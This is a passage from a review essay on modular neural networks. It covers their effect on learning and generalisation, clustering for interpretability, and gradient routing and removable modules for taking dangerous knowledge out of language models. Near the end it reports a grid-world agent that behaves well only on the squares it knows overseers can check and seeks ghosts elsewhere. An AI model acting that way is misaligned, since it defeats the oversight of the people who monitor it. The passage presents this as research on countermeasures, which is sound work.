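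Performing tasks simultaneously is a stronger reason for separate modules than switching between tasks, but only the tasks that overlap in time need separate modules. A drone that must constantly avoid obstacles while identifying animals could have a separate pathway for each of these tasks and share units among tasks it does occasionally. Ravi and colleagues propose extending their agent to choose which tasks get separate pathways and which share units, though it would have many more strategies to compare.

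Tasks that give the same stimulus different meanings fall in between. They can share the early processing of the stimulus, but the network has to keep the irrelevant feature from affecting the answer. Separate units can do this, and so can separate subspaces if later layers read only the relevant one.

The order of learning also matters. New tasks don't cause forgetting in shared parts if they can use those parts unchanged. But if a new task needs a step that the network lacks and can't produce from a new cue, the network must either change weights that old tasks depend on or add new units. The experiments on shared motifs mostly avoided this problem because their tasks were built from a small set of common steps. If the tasks in a sequence had less in common, a network could reuse less of what it had learned and would benefit more from keeping new learning separate.

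## Do these biases make networks learn faster and generalise further?

A modular network can outperform a monolithic one for reasons unrelated to its modules. It may have more weights, train for longer, or be tuned more carefully. A fair comparison keeps the number of weights, the data and the tuning equal, and few comparisons do all three. Results from Mittal and colleagues' oracle and Qian and colleagues' pre-divided networks suggest that modules help when a designer supplies the right division. It is less clear how much they help, or whether they still help when the designer knows the task less well.

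### Why the right modules should save data

Qian and colleagues found that the number of examples a network needs to discover a task's modules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A learner that already has the right modules should avoid this growth, because each module has only a few inputs.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, turned this reasoning into formulas for a network's error. They treat the network as a weighted sum of random features of its input. They also assume, with support from earlier work on regression, that a function's number of free parameters grows exponentially with its number of inputs m, as roughly Ω^(2m), where Ω is a constant. Fitting the theory to real networks gave Ω = 1.57, so each extra input multiplies the number of parameters by about 2.5, from about 91 for five inputs to 3,400 for nine.

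Their modular network adds up the outputs of K modules:

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σ fⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

Module fⱼ receives only Uⱼᵀx, one or a few weighted sums of the inputs, rather than the whole input x. The difficulty then depends on how many weighted sums each module receives, not on m. Boopathy and colleagues conclude that with enough examples for the size of the network, the number of examples needed to reach a given error doesn't grow with m.

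This conclusion holds only if the task has the same form as the network and training finds the best solution. The calculation also gives every module the same random features, so the weights of all the modules merge into one set and ten modules are no harder to learn than one. Ten unrelated functions would surely need more data than one, perhaps ten times as much. A realistic estimate is therefore that modularity reduces the growth in data needed from exponential to roughly proportional, which is still a very large saving.

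### Modules that have to find their inputs

In the main experiment, however, a modular network trained in the ordinary way from random weights needed more examples than a monolithic one. The target was a sum of wavy functions, each varying along its own direction in a space of two to nine dimensions.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training, which looks for the direction that each module should attend to. For any choice of directions, there is a set of weights that fits the training data exactly while staying as small as possible. Directions that don't match the task should need larger weights, so the search adjusts the directions to minimise

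yᵀK⁻¹y

where y holds the training targets and the matrix K (not the number of modules here) records how similar each pair of examples looks along those directions. The result equals the squared size of the weights. Ordinary training follows.

Started this way, the modular networks needed fewer examples than either alternative, and the advantage lasted as the number of inputs grew. The number of examples they needed still rose with the number of inputs, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of training.

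The researchers did not give the modular and monolithic networks equal numbers of weights or equal tuning. The best modular design had five modules for every component of the task, or 45 for nine inputs, each about as large as a monolithic network. They also tried a wider range of settings for their own method. The comparison between the two kinds of modular network is fairer, and it suggests that the benefit came from pointing the modules in the right directions, because modules alone made results worse.

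However, random modules had a lower error than the monolithic network in a variant of the task where each function depended on the distance from a point. The error was 1.30 for the monolithic network, 0.56 for random modules and 0.39 for aligned ones. The difference between the last two is within the margin of error.

They also tried photographs. Each input combined six small images, and the network had to name what was in each. Every combination of categories in the test was missing from training, and guessing would be right 10% of the time.

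| Network | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | 42.6% |
| Modular, random start | 45.3% |
| Modular, aligned start | 49.9% |

The monolithic network was at a disadvantage in two other ways. Each of the 32 modules had an input layer as large as the monolithic network's own. The modules also shared their weights beyond that layer, so the design had built-in knowledge that every photograph needs the same classifier.

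### When a shortcut competes with the rule

A network may also fail on new combinations because there is an easier way to get the right answers on the training examples. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) studies this with eight objects that are large or small, square or round, and red or blue. The network receives these three features and a position label that is unique to each object. Some of its outputs depend only on the features, and others give a separate response for each object. The network can produce the feature-dependent outputs by using the features or by memorising the answer for each position label. Both methods fit the training examples, but only using the features helps with a new object.

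A linear learner that uses only the features also needs fewer examples. It can work out the rule from three objects if no two are opposites, while one that uses positions must see all eight. Opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle, give a linear learner that uses the features the same information. Three objects chosen at random are enough 57% of the time, and four are enough 91% of the time.

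Jarvis and colleagues proved that a monolithic linear network in this setting never learns to rely on the features alone. Features and position labels both help reduce the error, so gradient descent strengthens the network's use of both. Suppose the network trains on four objects whose features vary independently, where each feature is 1 or −1 and each object's position label is 1. After training, 0.8 of its output for colour comes from the colour input and 0.2 from the position. A new object has a position the network has never seen, so the output is 0.8 instead of 1. If the position labels are stronger, the share from colour is smaller.

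Separating the outputs into two modules reduced the mixing but did not solve this problem. The network relied on the features alone only when one module received just the features and produced just the outputs that depend on them. If that module received any other information, it no longer specialised perfectly.

This definition is strict. A network can fail to meet it and still name the colour correctly, because an output of 0.8 has the right sign. The theorem shows that a leak between modules does harm, but the harm may be small if the shortcut is weak.

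Real data may contain strong shortcuts that make modules less reusable. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for recognising red that trains on many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to detect the logo instead, and then be of little use in finding a red ball. They also point out that modules in earlier designs, including Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, tended to work well only with the modules they were trained alongside, which limits the benefit of recombining them.

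A test with a more realistic network used images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to name each digit and also choose the full number from a thousand separate labels, 0 to 999. One convolutional network used the same layers for both jobs. Another split the jobs between two streams, each with half as many filters. Only the split network came close to zero error in naming the digits of new images. Extra capacity can't explain this, because the unconnected streams gave the split network about half as many weights between its convolutional layers. Both streams saw the whole image, so separating the outputs was enough here, although it is not enough in the linear theory.

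### Agents that separate belief from action

Researchers can look to the brain for ways to divide a task. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki (2024) trained artificial agents on a task that monkeys had already learned. A target appears on a virtual plain for 0.3 seconds, and the agent has to steer towards it with a joystick and stop within 65 centimetres of it. The plain has no lasting landmarks, so the agent must keep an estimate of its position, which the researchers call its belief.

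Each agent had an actor network, which chooses movements, and a critic network, which estimates how much reward will follow. The actor uses this estimate to improve during training, a common setup in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). In the holistic design, the actor and critic are each a single recurrent network. In the modular design, each has a recurrent network that maintains the belief and passes it to a second network without memory, which computes the action or the expected reward. The modular critic receives the chosen action only in its second network, so the first can't compute the reward expected from that action.

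All the agents learned the task within 10,000 trials, but those with modular critics learned sooner and took more efficient routes. The researchers then froze the weights and made the joystick 1.5 or 2 times as powerful. The fully modular agent made the smallest errors, about as small as the monkeys'. Agents with modular critics also coped better when an unexpected push moved them off course.

The agents could estimate their speed in two ways, by predicting it from the joystick command or by watching the ground move. During training, the predictions were twice as noisy as the visual signal (0.2 against 0.1), so the best estimate gives vision a weight of

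0.2² / (0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.8

The modular agent's belief came close to this ideal, while agents with holistic critics relied too much on their predictions. If the joystick doubles in power, an agent that gives vision a weight of 0.8 estimates its speed at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 times the expected value, close to the true value of 2. An agent with the weights reversed estimates 1.2, so it underestimates how far it has travelled and overshoots.

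The holistic agent outperformed the modular one in some other tasks, where its reliance on prediction helped. Its belief also improved with much longer training. The modular design therefore needed less experience on one family of tasks, for which its designers had chosen it. Every agent had the same number of training trials, but a two-stage network is also deeper than a single recurrent one, so the agents differed in more than how they divided the work.

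Other modular agents have outperformed standard designs. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) reports an advantage for a controller with separate modules for heading, memory and commands, but only on one task, which involved navigating around predators. In *Inductive Biases for Zero-shot Systematic Generalization in Language-informed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hashemi Dijujin, Razavi Rohani and colleagues built an agent from small networks that act as rules. For each object in view, the agent selects one rule and one other object as context. It follows written instructions in a grid world, such as putting a red ball next to a blue key. The researchers kept some kinds of instruction out of training and report that their agent handled them better than earlier designs did and needed less experience. They ran each model only twice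 per level, so chance could account for modest differences.

### A network that grows with its task

In *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024) added modules to a network as its task got harder. Each network reads a string of ones and zeros and reports whether the last N digits contain an odd number of ones. N rises by one when accuracy exceeds 98%. The monolithic network keeps the same neurons throughout and continues to train on every value of N it has reached. The modular network gets a new module of 5 to 20 neurons for each value of N. The new module starts as a copy of the previous one and receives input from it, while the weights of the older modules stay frozen.

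Networks with at least ten neurons per module solved a new level in every epoch (a fixed amount of training) and reached N = 60 in 60 epochs. One of them continued to N = 200. The monolithic networks plateaued much earlier. Modular networks trained up to N = 10 were also better than monolithic ones at learning harder levels with a little extra training. Random changes to the weights harmed the modular networks less than the monolithic ones, but changes to the neurons' built-in time constants harmed them more.

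The design suits this task almost perfectly. The answer for the last N digits can be computed from the new digit and the answer for N − 1 digits one step earlier. A new 1 switches that answer between "even" and "odd", and a new 0 leaves it unchanged. Each module receives the previous module's activity from exactly one step earlier, so it only has to combine two bits, and a copy of the previous module can already do nearly the same job.

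Hamidi and colleagues gave the modular and monolithic networks the same number of trainable weights at N = 30. Before that point the modular network had fewer weights, which makes its early lead more impressive. After that point only the modular network kept growing. It was also the only one that could copy a solution and freeze the original, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the modules alone contributed. One way to find out would be to start each new module from random weights.

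### An artificial cerebellum

Voce, Giannakakis and Clopath (2026), in *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning*, controlled the number of weights more closely. They added a module to a recurrent network of 64 units. The module is based on the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement and also contributes to thinking. At every step, it receives the recurrent units' activity and the current input, passes them through a layer of 256 units and then a smaller one, and sends an extra input back to each recurrent unit. The comparison network had no such module but had around 200 recurrent units, which gave it about the same number of weights.

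One task was the odd-or-even task, and the other was to report whether the last digit matched the one N − 1 steps earlier. Again, N rose whenever the network succeeded. In the last row of the table, training alternated between the tasks, and each task resumed at a higher level than it had reached before.

| | With the module | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, highest N | 34.7 | 31.0 |
| Odd or even, highest N | 19.0 | 16.3 |
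| Both at once, highest N | 22.3 | 16.7 |
| Both at once, epochs to half the best N | 157 | 539 |
| Switching, epochs to the next level after a switch | 31 | 60 |

The advantage was largest when the network had to do both tasks at once. It remained even when the researchers froze the recurrent units after the easiest level, since the network then took 238 epochs to reach the halfway point. Silencing the module after training reduced accuracy on the odd-or-even task almost to chance, so the network depended on the module.

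The module helps less when the recurrent network is stronger. When Voce and colleagues replaced the basic recurrent units with a GRU, a common type of network with learned gates that control its memory, the module no longer raised the highest N in the matching task (32.3 with the module and 33.7 without). It still helped in the odd-or-even task (16.3 with and 13.7 without). Some of the original benefit therefore probably came from compensating for poor memory control, which an ordinary gate can also do.

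The module also adds several layers of computation to each time step. Its advantage disappeared when it received only the current input and not the recurrent units' activity. A deeper recurrent network without the cerebellar layout might do as well, and comparing the two would show whether the layout matters. Both designs used the same learning rate, which may not have been the best for each. Each result comes from three runs.

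The switching result measures how quickly a network with separate output units for each task resumes learning one task after thousands of training steps on another. This switching is much slower than the trial-by-trial switching that psychologists study in people, and the result doesn't show how well the network remembered the old task.

### The same ability from a standard transformer

The strongest evidence against the need for modular design comes from experiments that change the training tasks. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, first tested 25 people on a made-up language. Some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations on them. The participants studied 14 instructions with their results, then carried out 10 new ones with 80.7% accuracy.

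The researchers then trained a standard transformer on a long series of short episodes, each with a new, randomly generated grammar. In every episode, the transformer received a few study examples and a new instruction to carry out. Because the meanings of the words changed between episodes, memorising them didn't help, and the transformer had to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them. Its weights stayed fixed after training.

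On the test that people took, the network was right 82.4% of the time when the researchers drew its answers at random according to the probabilities it gave them. When they took its most probable answers instead, the best of ten runs made no mistakes. On SCAN, where Csordás and colleagues found little sign of a reusable rule for "twice", its error rate for combining new words with familiar ones was below 1%.

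Transformers with the same architecture predicted people's answers much worse when they were trained differently. Lake and Baroni scored each model by the log-likelihood of those answers, where values closer to zero mean better predictions. The transformer trained on changing grammars scored −358, one trained without changing grammars scored −1,265, and one trained only to copy answers from its study examples scored −1,586.

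The transformer resembles people partly because its training included typical human mistakes at about the rates the researchers had observed. The SCAN result covers new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni also added some modularity to how the transformer processed its study examples, so that it could handle longer sequences.

They describe their method as free of hand-designed inductive biases, which is true of the network's internal structure. But they designed the grammars so that every episode rewarded combining familiar parts, and this is an inductive bias if the term includes training tasks.

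This approach also provides flexibility that the gated networks lacked. Through in-context learning, the transformer can start a new task after reading a few examples, without making errors first and without a gate for each task. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that large language models trained on ordinary text can also generalise compositionally in context, although nobody arranged their training tasks to teach this. One suggestion is that predicting some of the text requires combining new ideas or steps of reasoning from the same passage. Training on enough text may therefore work like training on Lake and Baroni's episodes.

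In its review of earlier work, *Circuit explained* notes that one earlier approach works in transformers with fewer than a million parameters, so a large model isn't essential. It adds that transformers have had trouble with recursive structures (those that contain smaller versions of themselves) and that modular architectures can also support compositional generalisation.

### Can scale replace a designed bias?

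These results fit a broader argument against designing biases into networks. A network's error usually falls steadily as it gets more data and more weights, so a general learner should eventually overtake a specialised one, and it may discover useful structure that no designer thought of. On this view, a modular bias helps only temporarily, if at all, and may permanently restrict what the network can learn. Goyal and Bengio partly agree, since they expect biases to matter less when data are plentiful.

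A bias can reduce the number of examples a network needs by a constant factor, or it can make the error fall faster as examples are added. Boopathy and colleagues cite many studies in which the error falls as a power of the number of examples, n^(−a). If a were 0.1, halving the error would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many examples. A bias that only halved the number of examples needed would matter little to anyone who could collect a thousand times as many. But if the right modules reduce the number of inputs that each part has to consider, they can increase a itself, and their advantage then grows with the amount of data. The theory of Boopathy and colleagues predicts this second kind of benefit, but only for tasks that divide in the way their network does.

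Defenders of designed biases can also reply that a thousandfold increase in data is often impossible. A robot's practice takes time and wears out its parts, and a medical study may have only a few hundred patients. If the designer knows how the task divides, building in that division takes little effort. The growing network is an extreme case of this, because its chain of modules mirrors the way the answer can be computed.

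The same examples show that the wrong structure can be worse than none. On Boopathy and colleagues' main task, networks with random modules needed more data than networks without modules, and the modular navigation agent did worse than the holistic one after some changes to the task. Jarvis and colleagues ask which biases are flexible enough to help without being tailored to one problem, and suggest sparsity as a candidate.

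For large language models, the disagreement is over whether the benefit of modules grows or shrinks with scale. Researchers could test this by training modular and monolithic models with the same computation and text, repeating the comparison for several amounts of text, and plotting the gap in performance. They can't predict that curve from the experiments on small networks, which cover a narrow range of sizes and mostly use tasks whose structure the designers already knew.

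## Do modular networks become easier to inspect and edit?

Modules might make large networks easier to understand and change, even if the networks learn just as well without them. This is mainly why modularity interests AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They can already confine a chosen subject to one module of a small language model and then remove it. There is much less evidence that modular networks are easier to understand.

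### Why alignment researchers care

The AI Safety Camp team that studied changing goals first asked whether trained networks keep their goals partly separate from their beliefs about the world and their plans, as people seem to. If they do, researchers could look for the part of a network that represents its goals and perhaps change it without damaging the rest. The team's experiments with small networks on the eight-pixel task did not test this.

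Another hope is that networks with human-like biases would generalise as people do. Children tend to group new objects by shape, while image classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on texture. Researchers have shifted a standard classifier towards shape by altering the textures in its training images. A network with such biases might also interpret a goal in an unfamiliar situation more as a person would. One proponent of this research is unsure how it would help solve an alignment problem, and warns that some human biases are prejudices that networks should not copy.

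Shallow Review's *Human inductive biases* describes a more ambitious version. People learn honesty, trust and a willingness to accept correction, so if researchers understood how, they might get AI systems to learn these too. It estimates that the equivalent of four people work on this full time. But a preference for shape is very different from honesty, and the experiments on shape don't test whether learning one human-like bias leads a network to learn others.

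### Rewarding separate clusters

The simplest argument for modularity is that a researcher could study one group of neurons at a time. Filan and colleagues hoped for this when they trained some of their networks to have clearer clusters, which cost little accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, tested whether such training helps. They divided a layer's units into clusters and measured how much of the connection strength stayed inside them:

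C = Σ (weights within clusters)² / Σ (all weights)²

If two weights of 2 lie within clusters and two weights of 1 cross between them, C is 8/10, or 0.8. An arbitrary division into k equal clusters gives about 1/k. Training then minimises

error − λC

where λ sets the strength of the reward for separation. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, C for four clusters rose from 0.24 to 0.97 after two epochs of further training.

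Golechha and colleagues also measured the size of the circuit for each category in a set of small photographs. They deleted as many weights as they could without losing performance on that category, then counted the rest. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more weights on average than those in the clustered one. For handwritten digits, the difference averaged about 38%. They report no loss of overall performance on the tasks they tried.

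Part of this reduction is automatic. When C is close to 1 with four equal clusters, about three quarters of the layer's weights are close to zero, so a circuit has fewer weights to use. A smaller circuit also isn't necessarily understandable. A small transformer with clusters learned addition modulo 113 using the same algorithm that researchers had already found in ordinary networks. Researchers could recognise the algorithm because they knew what to look for, so this doesn't show that clusters would help anyone discover an unfamiliar one.

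A different problem in GPT-2 is that the modules may not have distinct jobs. Golechha and colleagues took examples that the model handled correctly and left only one of four modules on at a time to test whether it was enough. For about 30% of the examples in the ordinary model, no single module was enough, compared with 1% in the clustered model. But for many examples in the clustered model, three of the four modules were each enough alone. If the modules had distinct jobs, usually only one would have been enough. Either the modules duplicate one another or the rest of the model depends little on them, and in both cases removing one module would rarely remove an ability.

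The method also may not scale. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported similar results for photographs in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, but withdrew the paper in July 2025. They explained that some of their interpretations were wrong and that the techniques had not scaled well, and referred readers to the 2025 paper. The circuit sizes given here come from the February version of the 2025 paper, which the team revised in July.

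Other researchers try to make networks understandable without clusters. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead splits a trained model's weights into subcomponents. It argues that if a model uses the same layer to look up the Eiffel Tower's city and to do arithmetic on months, it must keep the two from interfering to avoid wrong answers. Researchers could then study small groups of subcomponents. But some subcomponents are active nearly all the time and presumably interact with almost everything, so the separation would not be complete.

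### Choosing where a network learns something

With a clusterability loss, training determines what each cluster does. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), instead lets the designer choose which examples can change which parts of the network.

During training, each example sends an error signal back through the network, and gradient routing multiplies parts of that signal by a mask. Suppose an example about viruses sends signals of 0.4 and 0.3 to two hidden units. A mask of 0 and 1 changes these to 0 and 0.3, so the example changes the weights leading into the second unit but not those leading into the first. The network still uses both units to compute its answer.

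Cloud and colleagues first applied this to a network that compressed images of digits into a code of 32 numbers and then reconstructed them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the code and 5–9 to the other, and added an L1 penalty on the code. A new decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5–9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The test is demanding because a code trained on only one set of digits normally contains enough information to reconstruct the other set too.

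The results were less clear-cut in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 hidden units in each of eight layers. By itself, removing those units harmed the model's predictions on general text at least as much as on virology texts. Its loss, the average error in predicting the next token, rose by 1.94 on general text and by 1.69 on virology texts.

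They then repaired the model with a little training on general text, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two virology texts. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability than it originally did on virology and 3% less on general text. This is evidence that the model's knowledge of virology was partly localised, but removing it also left the model slightly worse at predicting general text.

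### Why incomplete labels can be enough

If developers can label the dangerous texts, they could leave them out of training. This is called data filtering, and it works well when the labels are complete. Cloud and colleagues compared it with routing in a small model trained on children's stories, aiming to remove the model's ability to predict stories about trees and forests. When every such story was labelled, filtering made the ability hardest to restore by retraining. When only some were labelled, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, but it also did more harm to the model's performance on other stories.

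They attribute this to what they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories forms useful units in the chosen region. When the network later trains on an unlabelled story about a forest, those units are already active and reduce the error, so the other weights change less. A design that used separate experts for labelled and unlabelled stories did not have this advantage, which fits the explanation.

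The original masks could still let an example about viruses change the weights leading out of a blocked unit. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) made the separation stricter by masking the updates to the weights themselves and treating examples differently according to their labels.

| Label | Reserved weights | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to remove | Change | Stay fixed |
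| Uncertain | Change | Change |
| Safe to keep | Switched off | Change |

They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and then removed its knowledge of biology. At any given level of performance on other subjects, it was worse at biology than models trained on data with biology filtered out. The method slowed training on other subjects by 6%.

They also measured how much biology text the model needed before it matched a model trained on everything at biology. It needed 92 million tokens, as many as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. A model whose training left out only biology needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal activity on a subject, needed 13 million.

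### Modules that developers can switch off

Filtering has another drawback, which Anthropic points out: it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vaccine researcher may need the virology that a developer wants to keep from the public. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, therefore built a language model with a removable module for each sensitive subject. They call the method GRAM. Each layer has a large core that is always on and several smaller modules:

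output = core(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where h is the layer's input, Eᵢ is module i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. No router chooses the modules. During training the label of the text does, and afterwards the developer does.

A text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Updating the core more often makes the model better at virology, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off. During some general training, a random module is also on, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

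Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. For example, if an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and the GRAM model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, the GRAM model scores 0.6. They first tried the method on children's stories with four removable topics.

| | Filtering | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
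| General stories | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Topics kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| A removed topic (deadlines) | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The last row shows how limited this kind of removal is. Most of a story about a deadline is ordinary language, so a model can predict much of it without the module.

In a model with 800 million parameters, the removable subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed almost as well as filtering, and it resisted later retraining better than methods that remove knowledge after training. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger models lost more of the removed abilities, while the retained ones stayed close to normal. One training run with four modules gives 16 combinations, while filtering needs a separate run for each.

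These are the strongest results so far for editing a language model through built-in modules. But the scores measure how well a model predicts text on a subject, which only indirectly shows whether it could help someone carry out an attack. The retraining test also used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the ability, even from a filtered model.

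### Labels and leftover copies

A module may contain more or less than its label suggests. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a language model's activity, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that dimension. This absorption helps a developer remove a whole subject using only a few labels, but it makes it harder to remove California and keep Oregon.

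A virology module might also learn the style of biomedical articles. Roland and colleagues included other scientific papers in the core's training to reduce this risk, but those papers came from a different archive than the virology articles. Asking the model virology questions in everyday language, with the module on and then off, would help separate knowledge from style.

Copies of the removed knowledge may also remain elsewhere in the network. The double-addition networks of Csordás and colleagues learned one operation in two places, and a language model can pick up some virology from general text. Retraining tests partly check for this, because a model with an intact copy should recover quickly. The biology model of Shilov and colleagues recovered no faster than models trained on filtered data. In tests on smaller models, they also found that larger models leaked less information from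 unlabelled examples into the other weights, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

However, even a filtered model may work out what is missing. In an online discussion of GRAM by Roland and colleagues, a participant asked whether the method would remain useful once models can keep learning and rediscover missing knowledge. One reply was that the method would at least make misuse more expensive, since the model might first have to read millions of tokens of virology.

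### Controlling a module without understanding it

Researchers can switch off a virology module without understanding how it works. Each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49 million weights, and Roland and colleagues did not need to interpret them. In 2021, a team at the AI Safety Camp warned that a modular network is not necessarily more interpretable. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) treats describing the modules as a further step, after training a network to form them and locating them.

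Cloud and colleagues reply that full understanding may be unnecessary if developers can control the few properties that matter most for safety. They suggest, for example, that developers could treat strong activity in a module as a sign that a model is using a dangerous ability. Their closest test of whether goals can be separated used an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost in a small grid world. They wanted it to choose the diamond, but they could check where it went only some of the time, and the agent could see which squares they could check. After ordinary training, the agent avoided ghosts on those squares and sought nearby ghosts on the others.

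With gradient routing, each checked episode updated only the expert for the destination the agent had reached. The researchers then used the diamond expert alone. With checks on 5% of the squares, it did about as well as agents trained with the other methods did with checks on 30%. So separating two behaviours can give better control than rewarding the right one, at least in this simple setting.

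But the researchers knew both behaviours in advance and built an expert for each. Cloud and colleagues note that the method requires whatever remains after ablation to behave sensibly, which isn't guaranteed. The AI Safety Camp team wanted to find the goals a network had formed during training, including ones nobody intended. A developer can't label examples of a goal nobody has thought of, so gradient routing could isolate such a goal only if it happened to be absorbed along with something the developer did label.
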